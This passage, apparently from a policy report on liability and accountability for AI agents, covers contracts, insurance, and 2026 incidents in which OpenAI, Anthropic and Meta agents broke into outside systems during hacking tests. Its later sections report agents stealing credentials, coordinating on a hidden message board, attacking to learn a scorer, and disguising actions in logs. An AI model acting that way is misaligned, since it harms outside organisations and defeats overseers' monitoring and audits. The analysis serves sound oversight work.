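| The contract has a separate $500,000 cap for leaks of personal data | $500,000 | $500,000 |
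| The retailer can't prove the breach | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The customers might sue the software company instead. If the retailer had promised to indemnify the company against claims arising from the retailer's use of the agent, the company could try to recover the whole $1 million from the retailer. The retailer could still claim $100,000 for the broken warranty, so it would again bear $900,000. But a court might refuse to apply the indemnity to the software company's own carelessness unless the wording clearly covered it.

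A low cap also weakens the software company's reason to test. Suppose testing costs $20,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of such a leak from 10 percent to 5 percent. It prevents an average of $50,000 a year in settlements, but the software company saves only $5,000 of that. The retailer saves the other $45,000, so it would gain by paying for the tests itself if it knew the software company was skipping them.

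Caps still have a reasonable purpose. A supplier that earns $100,000 a year from each of several hundred customers couldn't survive a few uncapped claims, and it doesn't control how many emails each customer lets the agent send. The retailer would do better to negotiate a higher cap for the losses it can least prevent than to demand no cap.

### What the AI companies' own terms provide

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, the customer is responsible for the actions that "dots" and other agentic features take on its behalf, including any purchases. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give these features, and must set appropriate limits and review their actions and communications. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to such terms, dates these duties to September 30.

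The standard is oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which is open to dispute. A customer could argue that nobody can review every message from an agent that works all night, and OpenAI could reply that the customer should have given the agent less access. The evidence on tired reviewers suggests that many customers will fail to meet this duty without noticing.

Those clauses apply only to agents that OpenAI provides. When a company builds its own agent on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's *Business terms* make the company "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking that they are accurate and suitable. If the refund agent used an OpenAI model, the software company would probably have trouble recovering its own $100,000 from OpenAI.

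OpenAI accepts one kind of loss by indemnifying business customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't apply if the customer ignored relevant safety features or combined the output with another company's products. Agents routinely combine a model's output with other companies' products, so a deployer should check whether this exception leaves it without indemnity. The indemnity also doesn't cover features still in testing.

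Anthropic's commercial terms have included a similar indemnity since January 2024, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The terms at that time excluded claims over uses that broke Anthropic's rules. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that those rules now require human oversight of high-impact decisions about people. If the exclusion still applies, a deployer that removes the human reviewer from such decisions could also lose its indemnity for claims arising from that use.

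Anthropic's consumer terms go further, making the user responsible for "all Actions" and requiring them to warrant that directing Claude to take an action will not break any applicable law. The woman whose assistant hacked a server to book her a class probably did not breach that warranty, since asking for a class is lawful. As between her and the provider, terms like these would still leave her responsible for the hacking.

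Dickinson Wright reported on November 9 that one of the biggest AI developers makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The article doesn't name the company, but the title and wording of the document it describes match Meta's planned Commercial Terms. *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes the clause, which has customers "assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features and the resulting content.

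That clause never took effect. Meta had put the new terms on hold by November 5, as Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) reports, and its older terms remain in force. Under those narrower terms, an advertiser who uses or publishes AI-generated advertisements must judge whether they are correct and fit for the public. The paused clause would also have covered changes the advertiser might never have seen, made by features that Meta had switched on automatically.

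Meta's customers already carry a good deal of risk without it. Under the Commercial Terms of March 2024, which ConductAtlas quotes, a business must indemnify Meta against claims related to its "services, actions, content or information" on Meta's products. Meta's Business AI Terms, which are not among the four documents in its notice of the pause, also require businesses to indemnify it for claims arising from their use of its Business Agents. In an example from National Law Review, an agent misstates a refund policy on WhatsApp, and the business may face its customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

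The way the providers divide these losses makes some sense. OpenAI and Anthropic know what they trained their models on, so they are well placed to bear copyright claims, while the customer chooses an agent's tools and tasks and can bear the losses that follow from those choices. The division works badly when the fault lies in the model, as with the confused serial numbers, because the customer cannot see or fix the flaw.

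### Where the contract stops

The 4,000 customers never agreed to the $100,000 cap. If the law gives them a claim against the software company, they can sue it for the full $1 million, and the cap affects only how the two companies divide the loss afterwards. The contract doesn't bind regulators either. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that liability for agents would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for an unforeseen result.

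Contracts can't exclude some liabilities. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and under the EU's new product liability rules, a maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Drafters allow for this, as in OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, which cap the company's total liability at $1,000 "to the fullest extent permitted by law" and don't exclude liability for indirect losses caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

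In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warns that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over agents' actions, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, so the warning is not a forecast, but it carries some weight because Anthropic wrote the caps and benefits if they hold.

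A customer may not be bound by the latest version of its contract. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) cites *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), in which a phone company posted new terms on its website without telling customers. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce them against a customer who didn't know of the change. A provider that announces a change clearly and treats continued use as acceptance has a better case, so the retailer should assign someone to read its suppliers' updates.

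A contract cannot make a bankrupt company pay money it doesn't have. If the retailer has $300,000 and no insurance, the software company's $100,000 brings the total available to $400,000, and the customers receive at most 40 cents for each dollar of the settlement. A developer relying on the retailer's indemnity would recover just as little.

### What insurers cover and exclude

A company can insure against some of the losses its contracts leave it with. General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and property damage. Professional and technology policies cover financial losses from faulty work, cyber policies cover intrusions and leaked data, and crime policies cover theft and fraud. Insurers designed these categories before companies used AI agents, and an agent's mistake may not clearly fit any of them. Anthropic's prospectus lists as an open question whether an agent's actions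 count as a product, a service or something else, and an insurer could dispute a claim over the same question.

Some insurers now exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Because each insurer decides whether to add the exclusions, two retailers using the same AI agent may have different protection.

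| Loss from the refund agent | Policy most likely to cover it | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A violent former partner finds and injures a customer after a leak | General liability | An exclusion for generative AI or for leaks of personal data |
| The agent emails 4,000 addresses to the wrong people | Cyber | Wording that requires an outside attack |
| A fraudster tricks the agent into paying $90,000 | Crime | Wording that requires the fraudster to deceive an employee |
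| The agent makes about 40 wrong refunds a month | Probably none | The retailer expects this loss as a running cost |

Specialist AI insurance has begun to appear. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, links insurance to AIUC-1, its own standard for agents, which addresses security, safety, reliability, data protection and accountability.

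Such insurers need evidence about the agent because they have few past claims to base a price on. The retailer could offer its test on 10,000 refunds, its hourly payment cap, its logs and the share of planted false claims that its reviewers catch. Its answers to the insurer must also be accurate, since an insurer can often reduce or refuse a payment if the applicant misdescribed the risk. A retailer that promised "human review of all payments above $500" could lose some or all of its cover for a claim if its reviewers spent 30 seconds on each payment.

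If the retailer's cyber policy covers the leak, with a $50,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit above it, the insurer pays $500,000 of the $900,000 left after the software company's $100,000 payment. The retailer pays the remaining $400,000 of the settlement.

### Compulsory cover on the nuclear model

Voluntary insurance doesn't help a victim if the party responsible chose not to buy it. One proposal would make insurance compulsory for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law on nuclear accidents. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal and technology experts discussed the proposal at a Congressional Internet Caucus event on October 13.

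Under the nuclear scheme, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The insurance also covers others who may be liable, such as the maker of a faulty valve, and after a major accident operators give up most of their defences. Victims therefore don't have to find out which company was at fault. The industry is not liable for losses above that total, and Congress decides what to do about them.

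Applied to AI, the scheme would put money for victims in place before an accident, so it would be available even if the laboratory responsible went bankrupt. Victims would also avoid much of the argument over which company in a chain caused the harm. Laboratories that had to pay for one another's accidents would also have a reason to object when a rival ran dangerous agents without proper isolation.

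The experts at the panel said that AI changes so fast that insurers would struggle to set a price, and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Shared weaknesses matter because they can cause many claims at once. For example, an insurer might cover 500 retailers, each with a 2 percent chance a year of a $1 million leak. It would expect ten claims a year, or $10 million, and might collect $20 million in premiums. If the leaks are unrelated, claims will exceed premiums in well under 1 percent of years. If all 500 retailers use the same model and fail together, the insurer will owe nothing in most years and $500 million about once in 50 years.

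A shared pool doesn't remove that problem, and an AI industry pool would have fewer contributors than the nuclear pool, which covers more than 90 American reactors. If six AI laboratories had to raise $16 billion in the same way, each would owe about $2.7 billion, perhaps just after the accident had driven away its customers and investors. Reactors are also licensed and easy to count, whereas anyone can modify an open model and run it on rented servers.

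A cap on the industry's total liability is harder to defend than the duty to insure, because it would leave the public with the worst losses and so give laboratories less reason to prevent them. Lawmakers could require insurance without capping liability, starting with the few companies that train the most capable models, and let premiums rise as evidence of danger grows. That would compensate more victims than the present system does, though it might not cover a disaster involving many companies at once.

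### Paying for a decision and answering for it

After the insurer and the two companies have paid, each of the 4,000 customers has $250 but may still not know why the agent could read so many addresses, who allowed the update, or whether it could happen again. Companies often settle without admitting fault and keep the terms confidential, so a quick payment can end the inquiry.

Insurers provide some accountability. An insurer can demand the logs, question the head of customer operations, raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy. This outside pressure may change the retailer's behaviour faster than a regulator would. But the insurer cares about the losses it has to pay, so if most victims of a leak never claim, it has little reason to press the retailer to hide addresses. It also has no duty to tell the customers what it learned.

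The law sometimes bars firms from passing on a penalty. The FCA, for example, forbids UK financial firms to insure against its fines. If an insurer paid the fine, the treasury would still receive the money, but the people whose conduct the fine was meant to change would hardly feel it. The same reasoning supports a large deductible on the retailer's policy, because a manager whose department bears part of each loss will read the test results more carefully.

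A contract clause that makes the retailer solely responsible can shift the whole loss to it, but the retailer still can't explain an update it never saw. The software company's engineers can explain it, but they may have no duty to do so once their employer has paid its $100,000. The retailer should therefore negotiate for explanations as well as money, by requiring the software company to report faults promptly, keep records of each update and answer an independent auditor's questions.

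The head of customer operations remains accountable for relying on that supplier and for the access she gave the agent. The directors can ask her why an untested update could reach 4,000 customers, and only someone with her authority can hold the next update until her own staff have tested it.

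## The 2026 agent intrusions as a test of accountability

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. All three companies have far more money and expertise than the invented retailer, and at least two had written rules on who may accept a risk. The intrusions are therefore a good test of whether risk acceptance, legal review, oversight and audit work when something goes badly wrong.

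### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

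Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents were probably involved and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 it told the public. By then Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities, as the blogger thezvi notes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

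The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 shows that its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's report mentions no decision to stop |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents in the hacking test, who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
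| July 5–7 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed the tests |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the hacking test and told Hugging Face |
| July 23–29 | Responders traced the remaining copies of the research model | OpenAI shut them down, the last on July 29 |

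*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from the first warning to the last shutdown. It also lists the 1,200 agents and their messages under June 27, which makes the advice given that day look worse than it was. METR dates those messages to July 8–13, so the on-call staff couldn't have seen them on June 27.

One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know the board existed or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Reed and colleagues describe knowledge and control being held by different companies in a supply chain, and the same separation occurred between people within OpenAI.

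### Who had accepted the risk

OpenAI's rules of April 2025 left the final decision on residual risk to the chief executive or someone he designated. In its account of the incident, OpenAI doesn't say whether either of them accepted the risk of running the test with fewer safeguards, and it names nobody else who did. It also doesn't state the risk, any conditions or an expiry date. It says only that the controls "balanced security and utility" in light of the threat as it then understood it. OpenAI may have an unpublished signed record, but an outsider can't tell who decided on that balance.

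Restarting the tests on July 7 called for a new decision about whether to accept the risk. Two days earlier, OpenAI had learned that agents could take over one of its own services, so any earlier acceptance was based on outdated information. OpenAI says that the tests resumed but doesn't say who approved the restart. Its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee reviewed the later investigation and repairs, but OpenAI doesn't say whether either considered the restart.

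Whoever made these decisions could accept the danger to OpenAI's own systems, but had no authority to accept it for Hugging Face, for the people whose exposed credentials the agents used, or for the customer of the cloud company Modal whose application the agents took over. A public body might have weighed the risk to these outsiders, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. A company may therefore face less outside scrutiny for running a dangerous model internally than for selling a safer one.

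The on-call staff who gave the advice on June 27 were watching a hacking test, in which some hacking is normal, and OpenAI was still working out in August which kinds of agent behaviour should trigger an escalation. OpenAI also doesn't say who received their advice or had the power to reject it. Blaming the staff alone would put them in the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, while whoever set the terms of the test would avoid scrutiny.

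### Legal review

OpenAI mentions lawyers only in its account of the response. Outside counsel helped manage it, and experts from the security firm CrowdStrike and elsewhere worked for counsel. The report describes no legal review before the test began or resumed.

Before the test, a lawyer could have asked what would happen under computer-misuse law if an agent used a stranger's login, who would have to notify the owner of a damaged system and how soon, and which events should trigger another review. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had been using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials since May 13. If OpenAI had required legal review after any use of a stranger's credentials, and had monitored for such use, a lawyer might have examined the test two months before the break-in.

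American companies often hire security experts through their lawyers, partly because this can help keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. OpenAI published a detailed account anyway, but chose what to include. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the security firm's own experts still saw unanswered questions about the standards and governance that would prevent similar incidents.

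### What METR's investigation added

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online, but METR found that they seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. If so, hiding the solutions better might not have removed their reason to break in. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

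In about 7 percent of the records, an agent had disguised some of what it was doing, although all the cases METR found were small experiments. An auditor who trusted the agents' own records could have been misled, so agents' log entries should go to storage the agents can't edit, just as the retailer sends log entries to storage its supplier can't edit.

METR's remit was much narrower than the public argument about the incident. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, when almost all the records METR reviewed were made. The parties agreed that METR wouldn't assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the damage extended or how OpenAI had investigated. METR could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge the June 27 advice or the July 7 restart.

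OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the records, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it.

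A commenter on METR's report, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law might need to require this for serious incidents. The criticism of the terms is fair, but METR's visit still produced findings that OpenAI's own report lacked, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to see more data.

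In July, before its first visit to OpenAI, METR had called for independent investigations that go further than this one did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for investigators to also trace misbehaviour to the training that encouraged it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months. But explaining why a model misbehaved wouldn't establish who allowed the test to continue. To find that out, investigators would also need the company's internal messages and the power to question its managers.

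### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. A parliamentary hearing followed on October 6.

OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection. The Australian government waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Some of the delay may have been reasonable, because a company needs some time to confirm that an intrusion was real. OpenAI was also reviewing months of its agents' activity and notifying the organisations affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But until OpenAI told the government, it couldn't use what OpenAI knew to check its own records or decide whether to warn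 anyone.

The dates don't show who at OpenAI decided when to notify the government, or whether a lawyer advised on it. The legal duty may also have been unclear. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, and contain much less about the duties of a company whose software broke in. The retailer could fill this gap by naming, in its own rules, someone who must contact an affected outsider within, say, 24 hours of a credible finding, even if the investigation is incomplete.

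OpenAI had no authority to accept this risk for Hugging Face or for the Australians who use Medicare. The hearing gave Australia's elected representatives a chance to examine what had happened, which METR's investigation didn't give Hugging Face's users. Legislators can demand an explanation at a hearing, but the hearing doesn't by itself penalize or compensate anyone.

### Anthropic, Meta and Irregular

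Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company disclosed a fourth case in September.

Anthropic explained that the tests had been misconfigured. This leaves open who approved the configuration, who accepted the risk that it was wrong, and whether anyone considered the law before connecting a hacking test to real systems. At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the public disclosure. Anthropic bore some of the consequences of its mistakes, because it halted external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

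One of Meta's test intrusions raised a different problem, because Meta blamed Irregular, its testing partner. Irregular may well have made the mistake. Whoever sets up a test environment is in the best position to check that the agent can't leave it. But the laboratory usually knows more about what its model can do, and it decides whether to have the model tested and who tests it.

A laboratory can delegate containing a test to a partner, but it should still answer for the decision to use that partner, as a federal agency does under NIST's rules. The laboratory should therefore have asked how the partner isolates its tests, told the partner about any earlier escapes, and agreed with it on who could stop the test. If the laboratory did all this and the partner ignored the agreement, most of the blame belongs to the partner, but a laboratory that asked nothing is also at fault.

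The organisation that the agent broke into needs to know promptly what happened and whom to ask for compensation, however the two companies divide the blame. A contract between a laboratory and its tester should state which of them will notify the organisation, because each may otherwise wait for the other to admit fault. An outside examiner would need both companies' records, since the laboratory's may show what the model tried to do and the tester's may show which systems it could reach.

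### The pauses and the shelved release

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's leaders used the power to stop work, which nobody had used in June. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models the company planned to deploy. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

More stoppages followed in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI ended the run. It then announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had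 shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In risk-treatment terms, OpenAI moved from accepting a risk to avoiding it, and gave up some revenue to do so. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is especially good evidence that someone could say no, because the company acted on its own test results before any customer came to harm. But the pauses don't show that outsiders had gained a say. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company would still decide for itself. The safety cases it proposed that month would change this only if someone outside the company could reject them.

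### Official inquiries and other consequences

*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, September 10, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had given OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. Hawley called it reckless to keep testing after the company had detected the behaviour. He is right to focus on that decision, because it concerns what people did once they knew. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate questions from other senators. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its answers to Hawley.

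The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the intrusion can't have prompted it. As of November 3, Nguyen and colleagues also listed a coalition of state attorneys general and separate inquiries in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Unlike METR, many of these authorities have legal powers to demand documents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would apply to future cases if it passes.

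Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, published on November 30, that Democrats will have a Senate majority from January. A Democrat will presumably then chair Hawley's subcommittee and may take over his inquiry. Hickok and Rotenberg want the Senate to work in public, and recall that nine closed forums on AI in 2023 left no comprehensive public record. A private briefing could satisfy the senators but leave Hugging Face's users uninformed.

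Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, and may have had good commercial reasons. However, a lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to produce documents about the restart and required its managers to explain themselves under oath. Hugging Face's users and the other affected organisations can still bring their own claims, but they probably lost less and would find a case harder to fund. This makes the public authorities more important, because they can proceed even when the main victim doesn't sue.

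OpenAI's report doesn't mention any consequence for the people who approved the test or allowed it to continue. The employees known to have lost their jobs afterwards, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, came from its safety teams. KJZZ reports that OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October, and that two of the three had helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it remains committed to outside evaluators.

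Nguyen and colleagues treat the dismissals as revealing, but the public evidence doesn't establish which side is right. Whichever is, the dismissals could weaken future audits, because METR's account depended on employees who were willing to answer questions, and the three warned that their former colleagues now felt less free to speak. OpenAI could reduce that fear by letting an independent reviewer examine the dismissals, without publishing the sensitive information it says it was protecting.

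### Whether better containment would have sufficed

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts blame a badly built test environment, but argues that this misses the point that an AI system had gone rogue. OpenAI's later experiments partly support the experts' explanation. When its models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

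OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the event, when it knew what to look for. The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring at the scale of the test. It would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent that finds a useful password can pass it on to the rest. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Whether that measurement was worth the risk to outsiders was a judgment for people to make, and leaving the safeguards on wouldn't have replaced it.

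OpenAI strengthened its containment on July 5 and 6, before the break-in, and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again on July 8. Stronger protections might have held, but somebody had to judge whether the ones in place were good enough to resume testing, and that judgement was wrong.

The warning system worked on June 27. Responders received an alert and traced it to the right test, but people decided to let the test continue. An automatic stop might have worked better. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds. This seems sensible, since losing some hours of testing to a needless stop is less serious than the harm a missed stop can do to people who never agreed to the test. A rule like this would probably have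 stopped the agents two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

After an automatic stop, the laboratory must still decide when to restart. OpenAI recognises this in its plan, which includes clarifying who has the right to pause work, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Notification is the clearest example of a decision that containment can't replace, since a company has outsiders to notify only after its containment has failed. Improving the test environment in July would not have alerted the Australian government about Medicare any sooner.

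The two readings are therefore compatible. Better containment would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and people at OpenAI were responsible for deciding whether the existing containment was good enough. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may build the company's defence for it. That risk is real, but investigators can't judge whether a restart was reasonable without knowing what the agents had already shown they could do. They should ask OpenAI for the names and records behind the advice of June 27, the restart of July 7 and the weeks that passed before Australia heard about Medicare.
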